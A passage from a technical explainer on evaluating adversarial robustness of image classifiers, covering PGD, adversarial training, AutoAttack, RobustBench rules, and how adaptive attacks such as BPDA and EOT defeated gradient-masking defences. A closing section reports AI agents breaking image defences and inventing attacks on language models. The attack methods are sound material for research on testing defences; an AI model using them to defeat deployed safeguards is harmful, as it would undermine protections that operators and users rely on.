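| Random start | 8 | 113 | 251 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.4 | −0.01 | 0.2 |
| After a step of 2 | 10 | 111 | 253 |
| After projection | 10 | 112 | 253 |

The middle pixel moves as far as the others despite its tiny gradient, because the update uses only the gradient's sign. Its new value of 111 is one brightness level below the allowed range, so the projection raises it to 112. The attacker then recalculates the gradient at the new image, where some of the signs may differ, and repeats the update. Seven updates can move a value by up to 14 brightness levels, enough to reach either end of the range from the original brightness.

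A search can end at an image that the network labels correctly even when the range contains another that it mislabels. The attacker can restart from other random points and keep any version that causes an error. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, 90.4% against 20 starts of 40 steps each, and 89.3% against 20 starts of 100 steps each.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a few images to see whether more restarts would help. The runs ended at many different altered images, but nearly all had about the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that there could still be rare images with a much higher loss, which PGD would be unlikely to find.

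### Adversarial training

The attacker wants to maximise the loss, and the defender wants parameters that keep this maximum low. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the defender's problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training solves it approximately. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked copies. The next batch needs a new attack because the network has changed. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10, so each batch required eight gradient calculations instead of one.

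Every parameter adjustment changes which attacks are the worst, so it isn't obvious that this procedure should work. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, shows that a small adjustment against the current worst attack lowers the maximum loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

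Robustness depends on the strength of the attack used in training and on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method at the full budget, the networks learned to recognise its narrow range of alterations and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify unmodified images.

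Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that training needs without causing this failure, which they call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed in half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard. With the safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The only method that scored higher in that comparison used multi-step attacks and needed several times as much computation.

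### One network, many scores

Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with several attacks, each limited to perturbations of 8/255. Some attackers had full access to the network. Others prepared their images on a substitute network and then used them to attack the trained one.

| Attack | Network used to prepare it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step | The network itself | 56.1% |
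| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| One step | A separately trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| One step | An ordinarily trained version | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An ordinarily trained version | 86.0% |

A tester who used only attack images prepared on the ordinarily trained version would have measured the network's robust accuracy as about 86%, close to its clean accuracy. The true figure is at most 45.8%. Most of the gap comes from the attacker's access to the network, since preparing a 7-step PGD attack on the network itself rather than on the ordinary version lowers the score by 36 points. Going from 7 steps to 20 lowers it by about 4 more.

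In 2017, 45.8% was a large improvement, since ordinary networks get almost nothing right under such attacks. Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory" and published the network with an open challenge to break it. Croce and Hein tested a released version with a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Their stronger attacks lowered the robust accuracy to 44.04%, so the conjecture about PGD was roughly right for this network, though it was much less accurate for some other defences.

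### How AutoAttack improves on PGD

Croce and Hein blamed many inflated scores on PGD's fixed step size and its loss function. The attack can jump back and forth over the best image if the steps are large, or get stuck near the start if they are small. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), begins with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. The tester chooses only the number of steps.

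An example shows the problem with the loss function. A classifier gives every class a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Suppose the scores for a photograph of a cat are 10 for cat, 7 for dog and 4 for deer. The probability of "cat" is then about 95%, and the gradient shows how to change the image to lower it. If the designer multiplies all scores by 1,000, the classifier still gives the same answers, but the probability of "cat" is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the same altered images still cause errors.

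Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat photograph, the formula gives $-(10-7)/(10-4)=-0.5$, with or without the factor of 1,000. The value is positive when a wrong class has the highest score.

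On 43 networks, the best standard version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new loss. Replacing PGD with APGD while keeping the new loss lowered the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks that search in different ways:

| Attack | Goal | Information | Effort per image |
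|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label | Gradients | 100 steps |
| APGD with a targeted version of DLR | Nine wrong labels, one at a time | Gradients | 100 steps per label |
| FAB | The smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | Gradients | 100 steps per label |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | Scores only | Up to 5,000 queries |

Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. This selection makes it an active attack rather than a test with random noise. It needs no gradients, so it can succeed where the three other attacks have no useful gradient to follow.

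AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, so testers can compare results and can't choose a weak attack by accident. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 networks from published defences, all of which give the same output every time for the same input. It found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one network, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one the network's designers had found with 180 restarts of a PGD variant.

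### Why all four attacks must fail

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and tries each one only on the images on which all earlier attacks failed. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, since a real attacker would use whichever method worked.

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) shows how misleading the result of a single attack can be. It tests face classifiers with defences designed to stop an attacker from using the network to reconstruct faces from its training data, not to resist altered inputs. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-152 networks at a budget of 0.031, with the attacks run on 1,024 images.

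| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 16.9% | 88.8% | 0% |
| NegLS | 90.6% | 78.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

NegLS and the privacy defence MID both have a robust accuracy of 0%, but each looks robust under one of the attacks. With Square Attack alone, MID appears to raise robust accuracy from 0.2% to 88.8%. With cross-entropy APGD alone, MID looks useless but NegLS looks strong. The NegLS result is consistent with vanished cross-entropy gradients, because targeted APGD, which uses a different loss, succeeded on every image.

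Averaging the four results would not solve the problem. The average for MID, 26.9%, does not correspond to any real attacker. Croce and colleagues mention that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, made the same mistake by reporting average instead of worst-case results over several attacks.

Even the best single attack can overstate robustness, because different attacks succeed on different images. MID still classified about nine of the 1,024 images correctly under each APGD version, but it classified none correctly under all four attacks. The extra attacks may add nothing for networks with informative gradients. In the experiments in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, FAB and Square Attack found no errors that APGD had missed.

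### RobustBench's rules

A fixed set of attacks can still fail on an unusual defence, so RobustBench restricts what it accepts. Croce and colleagues set three conditions for a network:

- Its gradients with respect to the input must generally not be zero. Some defences round the input, which leaves the attacker no slope to follow.
- It must give the same output every time it receives the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy and means that an image can be right on one run and wrong on the next.
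- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, as some defences do. Calculating gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

They argue that most defences outside these rules make attacks harder to run without removing many of the errors. They also admit that the rules have drawbacks. Randomness can be useful, for example, and some mathematical guarantees depend on added noise. The ranking therefore covers networks whose robustness AutoAttack can measure reliably, and a defence's absence from it is not evidence of weakness.

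Designers who want their network listed must have a public paper and give the maintainers the trained network, though they needn't publish the network itself. The maintainers then run AutoAttack on it themselves. They may temporarily list a network they haven't received, marked as unverified.

AutoAttack also warns that its result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient attacks have run. Square Attack uses less information than they do, so it shouldn't find many errors that they missed. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a defence with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack had lowered it to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the accuracy fell to 7.4%.

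Anyone may submit the result of a stronger attack. The ranking has one column for the AutoAttack score and another for the lowest score any attack has achieved.

### Current scores

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench listed at 8/255. Their mean clean accuracy was 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. These averages reflect the field's history more than its present ability, because the networks date from 2018 to 2024 and some of their designers aimed for low training compute or small size. The network with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, had a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

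The network that set that record scores lower under a stronger attack. It has an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. In a copy of the ranking from April 2026, RobustBench gives 73.10% as the network's best known robust accuracy. This lower figure comes from APGD with a substitute gradient for the parts of a network that block the real one, which AutoAttack doesn't use. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71% and now ranks first. MeanSparse had appeared to raise robust accuracy by 1.6 points, but under the best attacks the network scores 0.6 points lower with it than without it.

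The ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, has the same pattern. MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score of the leading network from 42.67% to 44.78%, and the adjusted attack then reduced it to 42.25%.

One vision transformer outside the RobustBench ranking has a higher score than the ranking's leader. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported its results in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*: 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The best accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10 are therefore around 74% to 75%, compared with 44% for the 2017 network.

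Much of this progress came from more data, larger networks and longer training. The training method of Wu and colleagues is a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, which penalises the network for treating an image and its attacked copy differently. They also added 50 million artificial images from an image generator. In a smaller experiment, they varied the share of artificial images and measured robustness with 40-step PGD:

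| Artificial share of training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

With the artificial images, a medium-sized transformer reached 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes of training and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger one trained for 10,000 passes reached the final result of 74.97%. The RobustBench leader also used artificial images, 300 million of them.

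The leading network on RobustBench gets 632 of 10,000 test photographs wrong without any attack. Known attacks can change its answer on another 1,997, and it still classifies the other 7,371 correctly under these attacks. On a different sample of the same size, its robust accuracy could easily be almost a percentage point higher or lower by chance, so small differences at the top of the ranking deserve little weight.

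### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unmodified images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Recent methods haven't eliminated the problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raises robust accuracy but slightly lowers clean accuracy, and calls this a common trade-off.

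Bunzel points out that papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate an ordinary network would be, so readers can't see how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust. He compared the robust networks with several kinds of ordinary network. The table gives two of these comparisons, one with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and one with the best ordinary network for the same data.

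| Test | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below a similar network | Points below the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The comparison with similar networks is better evidence about the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks often also differ in design and training data. It is still approximate, because Bunzel had to substitute a related design for about half of the networks. When he kept only exact matches, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was 7.92 points, about the same as before, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 17.47 points to 13.96.

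The best robust networks lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary network at 99.5%. The transformer of Wu and colleagues is 3.7 points below that network. In their experiment with artificial images, clean and robust accuracy mostly rose together, so part of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from having too little training data.

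Even with plenty of data, putting more emphasis on robustness in training can lower clean accuracy without making the model more robust. TRADES has a setting, $\beta$, that controls how heavily training penalises the model for treating an image and its attacked copy differently. When Wu and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy hardly changed, peaking at 71.31% when $\beta$ was 3.

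Whether robustness is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. A network with 93.68% clean accuracy makes about 6 errors per 100 clean images, while the best ordinary network makes fewer than one. If nobody attacks the system, its users get the extra errors without any benefit from the robustness.

### Upper and lower bounds

All these scores are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of images the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. A new attack can lower a score, as happened to MeanSparse, but never raise it.

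Formal verification works from the other side. It tries to prove that no permitted change to an image can alter the answer, and the share of images with such a proof is a lower bound. Together they give

$$\text{verified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

A simple verification method follows ranges of numbers through the network. At 8/255, a pixel with brightness 120 can be anywhere from 112 to 128. From the pixel ranges, the method calculates a range for every number in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the class scores. Suppose the score for "cat" must lie between 5 and 7 and all other scores between 2 and 4. Then "cat" always wins, so no attack within the budget can succeed.

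If the range for "cat" is 3 to 7 instead, the ranges overlap and the result is inconclusive. The image may still be safe, since calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones. For example, suppose a network calculates the same quantity twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero. But if the method tracks only the range of each copy, 4 to 6, it gives a range of −2 to 2 for the difference. Such overestimates accumulate from layer to layer, and in a large network the final ranges can be too wide to prove anything.

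More exact methods exist, but they are too slow for large networks. Croce and colleagues note that calculating the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for very small networks, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They add that lower bounds are often far below the true value, particularly for networks not trained with verification in mind. RobustBench therefore publishes only upper bounds.

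When designers do train a network for verification, the upper and lower bounds on its accuracy under attack can be very close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network of this kind with a budget of 0.3. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, which is a valid upper bound, and AutoAttack lowered that bound to 93.96%. Verification had already proved that no attack within the budget could succeed on at least 93.32% of the test images. The true figure is between 93.32% and 93.96%, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

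The gap has been much wider for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that networks with provable guarantees could not yet compete with adversarially trained ones at large budgets. The main evidence for the leading scores is therefore that repeated attacks have failed to lower them. The network from 2017 has been tested the most. By 2021, the best attack on it was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second best, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. This suggests that new attacks would lower its score very little, although the existing attacks may be similar because their designers all practised on the same network. Newer networks have been tested for fewer years, so their scores could fall by more.

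## Why do defences pass fixed tests and then fail?

A fixed test uses attacks prepared without regard to the defence, so a defence can pass by stopping those attacks even if many other altered images still fool the model. In two re-evaluations from 2018 and 2020, researchers adapted their attacks to each of 22 published defences and got past 20 of them, completely or in part. Many of these defences had made the model's errors harder to find without removing them.

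### Who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues describe attack and defence as a game and ask which side has to commit first. An attacker who commits first picks a way of altering images that does not depend on the defender's model. The altered images then follow a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can search for images that the finished model gets wrong. The defender then has no fixed distribution to learn, because changing the model also changes the attack.

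If $R(f,A)$ is the error rate of defence $f$ under attack $A$, then

$$\max_A\,\min_f R(f,A)\;\le\;\min_f\,\max_A R(f,A)$$

The attacker commits first on the left and the defender responds, while the order is reversed on the right. Suppose there are two attacks and two defences, and each defence stops only one of the attacks. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the matching defence and the error rate is 0%. If the defender commits first, the attacker uses the other attack and the error rate is 100%.

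A fixed test measures the left side. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against one-step attacks did well by this measure but had no robustness to PGD. In practice the defender usually moves first, because a model in use stays the same while attackers study it. The defender may later retrain the model, but attackers can then study the new version.

### Robustness as a negative goal

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it amounts to a claim that no permitted attack works. No number of failed attacks can prove this, since a single success would refute it. Failed attacks are evidence only if they had a real chance of success. Existing attacks with default settings often have little chance against a new defence, because their designers tuned them to older ones.

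Kerckhoffs' principle leads to the same standard, because it assumes that the attacker knows the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in an earlier paper to show that some defences failed even against a weak one, but they now discourage others from citing that paper to support such tests.

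Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. They argue that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### How rounding removes the gradient

Gradient masking means making the gradient that PGD follows useless to the attacker while leaving the errors in place. A simple way to do this is to round the image before the network sees it. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16:

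| Original brightness | After rounding | Raised by 1, then rounded | Raised by 8, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 114 | 112 | 112 | 128 |
| 118 | 112 | 112 | 128 |

A tiny change to any of these values does not change the rounded image or the loss, so the gradient is zero for every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image at its random starting point, and the test in effect measures robustness to random noise.

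The defence does not remove the errors. Of the 16 brightness levels that round to 112, the upper eight round to 128 when the attacker adds 8, and the lower eight still round to 112. If brightness values are spread evenly, half of the pixels change by 16 levels and half do not change, so the average change is 8 levels, the same as without the defence. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with a margin of 1, the best attack at 8/255 would still lower the score by about 1.93.

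Athalye and colleagues restore the attack with a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the rounding step. Rounding changes the image only a little, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can pretend when calculating the gradient that $g$ changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker rounds the image, calculates the network's gradient at the rounded version, and uses the signs of that gradient to change the unrounded image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. The attacker must keep the real rounding when running the network forwards. Against some defences, using an approximation in the forward run as well as for the gradient made the attack much weaker or useless.

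The same method works on JPEG compression, which also rounds numbers. One group had proposed both, along with three other image transformations, as defences for ImageNet classifiers. In the group's own tests, the strongest of the five kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0% with the smallest perturbation budget the group had considered, and made the classifier give every image the wrong label they had chosen for it.

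### Why attacked images can be fragile

Rounding and noise also stop some fixed attacks for a reason unrelated to gradients. Many attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so they stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can push the image back across it. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, used such an attack to reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.56% to 0%. They then tested five simple defences on the attacked images, including compression, coarser colours and random noise, and each brought accuracy back to about 85% with the right settings.

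An attacker who expects such a defence can push the image further past the boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan also tested an attacker who knew only that the defender disturbed the image somehow, and guessed that the disturbance was one kind of random noise. This attacker's images lowered accuracy to 3.05% on a compression defence and 23.35% on one that reduced the number of colours. Defences that used two other kinds of noise kept accuracy higher, at 23.80% and 39.15%, but still far below 85%.

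### Averaging over a random defence

Other defences change the image or the network at random each time they run. The gradient then differs from run to run, and a step that helps the attacker in one run may not help in the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If $t$ is the random change,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)),y)$$

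where $t_1$ to $t_k$ are $k$ random draws. The random parts of the gradients mostly cancel and the shared part remains. For example, suppose the shared part for one pixel is 1 and the random part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. A single run gives the right sign 63% of the time, an average of 10 runs 85% of the time, and an average of 100 runs more than 99.9% of the time.

One defence for ImageNet resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, with about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers reduced accuracy to 32.8% by attacking a small set of combinations together, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over a sample of combinations at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only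 if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten. Choosing a new combination each time did not protect the classifier because the same altered image caused errors in nearly every combination.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that claimed robustness to white-box attacks but gave no mathematical proof. Seven defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table compares accuracy in the designers' own tests with accuracy under the new attacks for some of the defences. Budgets differ between rows, but each new attack stayed within the defence's own threat model.

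| Defence | Data | Designers' tests | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and placement | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like rounding, the encoding changes in jumps. The designers combined it with adversarial training, but they trained against an attack that worked poorly on such jumps. The resulting network was less robust than one with adversarial training alone.

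PixelDefend uses an image generator to move each picture towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its designers thought a full attack impractical because the gradient would have to pass through a very long calculation. BPDA avoided this by approximating the whole calculation at once.

The partly defeated defence, Defense-GAN, also used an image generator and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under attack. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the levels claimed in the two remaining papers, which both used forms of adversarial training. Masked gradients were therefore common but not universal among the defences.

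### How much did targeted testing hide?

The original evaluation of adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet used only targeted attacks, but that choice explains almost none of the defence's failure. When Engstrom and colleagues switched to untargeted attacks, accuracy fell by only another half a percentage point.

The main fault was that the search stopped too early. Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten attack steps. Using the designers' evaluation code, Engstrom and colleagues found that increasing the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 sharply reduced accuracy, and their final attack ran for up to 1,000. Because the loss was bumpy near the images, the attack needed more steps to find errors, but it still found them.

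In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on one released model and varied only the search for adversarial inputs. The model was 31.8% accurate after 10 attack steps, 10.0% after 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when they repeated the longer attack from 100 random starting points.

Logit squeezing, a related method, trains the network to keep its internal scores small. On MNIST, the network's accuracy fell from 70.6% under the standard attack to 5.0% under an attack with larger steps and 10,000 restarts. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 88.0% under the same attacks, so the stronger attack doesn't make every defence fail.

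Training on targeted attacks may have done more harm than training on untargeted ones. When Mosbach and colleagues trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, those trained on untargeted attacks kept 17.9% accuracy under the strongest targeted test, compared with 9.4% for those trained on targeted attacks. With attacked images only, the order was reversed, with 12.5% for untargeted training and 16.3% for targeted, but the network trained on untargeted attacks was then only 19.6% accurate on clean images.

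### Thirteen defences from 2020

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether these better tests were good enough. They got past all thirteen and offered their results to the designers. The designers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results.

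| Defence | What the new attack changed | Claimed accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Estimated the slope from 20,000 small changes | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Removed unstable calculations and aimed at several wrong labels | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Searched harder | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged over the defence's randomness | 57% | 43.9% |

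The ensemble diversity defence, which combines several networks trained to disagree, largely failed against a better-tuned version of the attack its designers had used. They had run ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum permitted change, so the attack could reach that limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps then reduced it to 10%, and trying three times on each image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, developed after the defence was published, reduced it to zero.

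Mixup inference is a defence that blends each input with other random images and averages the network's answers. Its original evaluation included an adaptive attack, which ran several ordinary attacks and averaged the resulting images, but this did not take the blending into account. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the whole defence. Their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, hardly better than the 42.5% of the same network without the blending.

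Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues warn against this with an informal rule that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. An attack is adaptive only relative to a particular defence, and once its code is public it becomes a fixed attack for designers of later defences. The new attacks were mostly simpler than the ones they replaced, and all used methods that were already well known.

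Tramèr and colleagues showed that the original tests had all overestimated robustness. They did not reduce every accuracy to zero, and they do not claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly. A reader can often spot them in a paper without running any code.

| Sign | What it reveals |
|---|---|
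| Many steps do worse than one step | The search is getting stuck, since a longer attack should do at least as well |
| Doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy | The attack stopped too early |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | The gradient is misleading, since extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | The attack misses errors that it could reach, since the larger range includes the smaller one |
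| Accuracy stays above the level of guessing with an unlimited budget | The attack is failing, since the attacker could replace the image altogether |
| The attack fails even with the defence switched off | The fault is in the attack or its settings |

The original paper on thermometer encoding contained one of these signs. Attack images prepared on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, but the white-box attack left it at 80%. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy with a budget of half the brightness scale, enough to turn every picture the same grey.

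Gradient masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports it in voting-data classifiers that had no defence designed to hide gradients. Some were so confident that numerical rounding made the gradient vanish, which a modified loss function fixed. On another network, the success of a standard attack did not rise steadily with the budget.

Carlini and colleagues caution that a useless defence could pass every item on their longer checklist, and that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences then known, does not meet them all. A check can also mislead. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a network that adds random noise at every layer, and found that a black-box attack which follows the decision boundary did badly because the noise kept moving the boundary. Such a result normally suggests that the gradients are sound, but averaging them over ten runs lowered accuracy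 by about 10% more than ordinary PGD did, so the noise had been hiding part of the gradient.

### Image defences since 2025

Newer defences have repeated some of these failures. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, in the hope of removing the attack too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, summarises 2025 work in which this defence collapsed once attackers calculated the gradient correctly and sampled the defence's random noise enough times. The review also covers a finding that the training method TRADES can mask gradients at certain settings.

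Some compression defences have done better. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares methods that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One lost its apparent robustness under adaptive attacks, as expected. The methods that produced realistic-looking reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. PGD with true gradients was usually the best attack on them or a close second, which suggests that they weren't simply masking gradients. But at a perturbation budget of 16/255, an attack with substitute gradients sometimes did better, so there may be some masking there.

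*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) shows how hard it is to decide whether a test is adaptive. It proposes a defence that misleads attackers who can see only the model's scores, tests it with two existing adaptive attacks, and reports the result of the more successful one. One of the attacks, EOT, averages away randomness, but according to the paper the defence relies on a consistent bias, which averaging does not remove. EOT's failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness. An attack designed to estimate and correct the bias would be a better test. The other attack, which looks for patterns in a defence's behaviour, comes closer to this.

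*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows that the problem extends beyond altered images to defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a classifier's training pictures. The designers had tested these defences using fixed attacks with fixed settings, but simple adjustments to the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

### Can software write adaptive attacks?

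Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked thirteen defences, argued in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein had run AutoAttack on four of those defences, and on two of the four it succeeded only partly, whereas the attacks of Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many defences, such as those that reject suspicious inputs.

Much of the work of attacking image classifiers, though, was already automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts how researchers found that algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, break image defences far better than any person could by hand, while for language models expert humans still found attacks that the algorithms missed. People still had to adapt the attack code to each image defence, and AI systems that write code can now do part of that job.

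*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and respond to the results, can break defences against altered images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions from a training course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unaltered images.

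The agent works in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 published defences it got through at each stage when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic.

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The agent never got more than a third of the defences to run properly. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library. Masked gradients caused most of the later failures. In one case the agent used the sum of the pixels as a substitute gradient, which gave no useful direction. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix.

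The success rate of 11 in 51, or about 21%, soon rose. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These 2025 figures probably understate what current models can do. AI agents have also begun to invent attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), their algorithms for attacking language models beat more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes that new defences should at least be tested against this kind of automated research.

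### Cost and comparability

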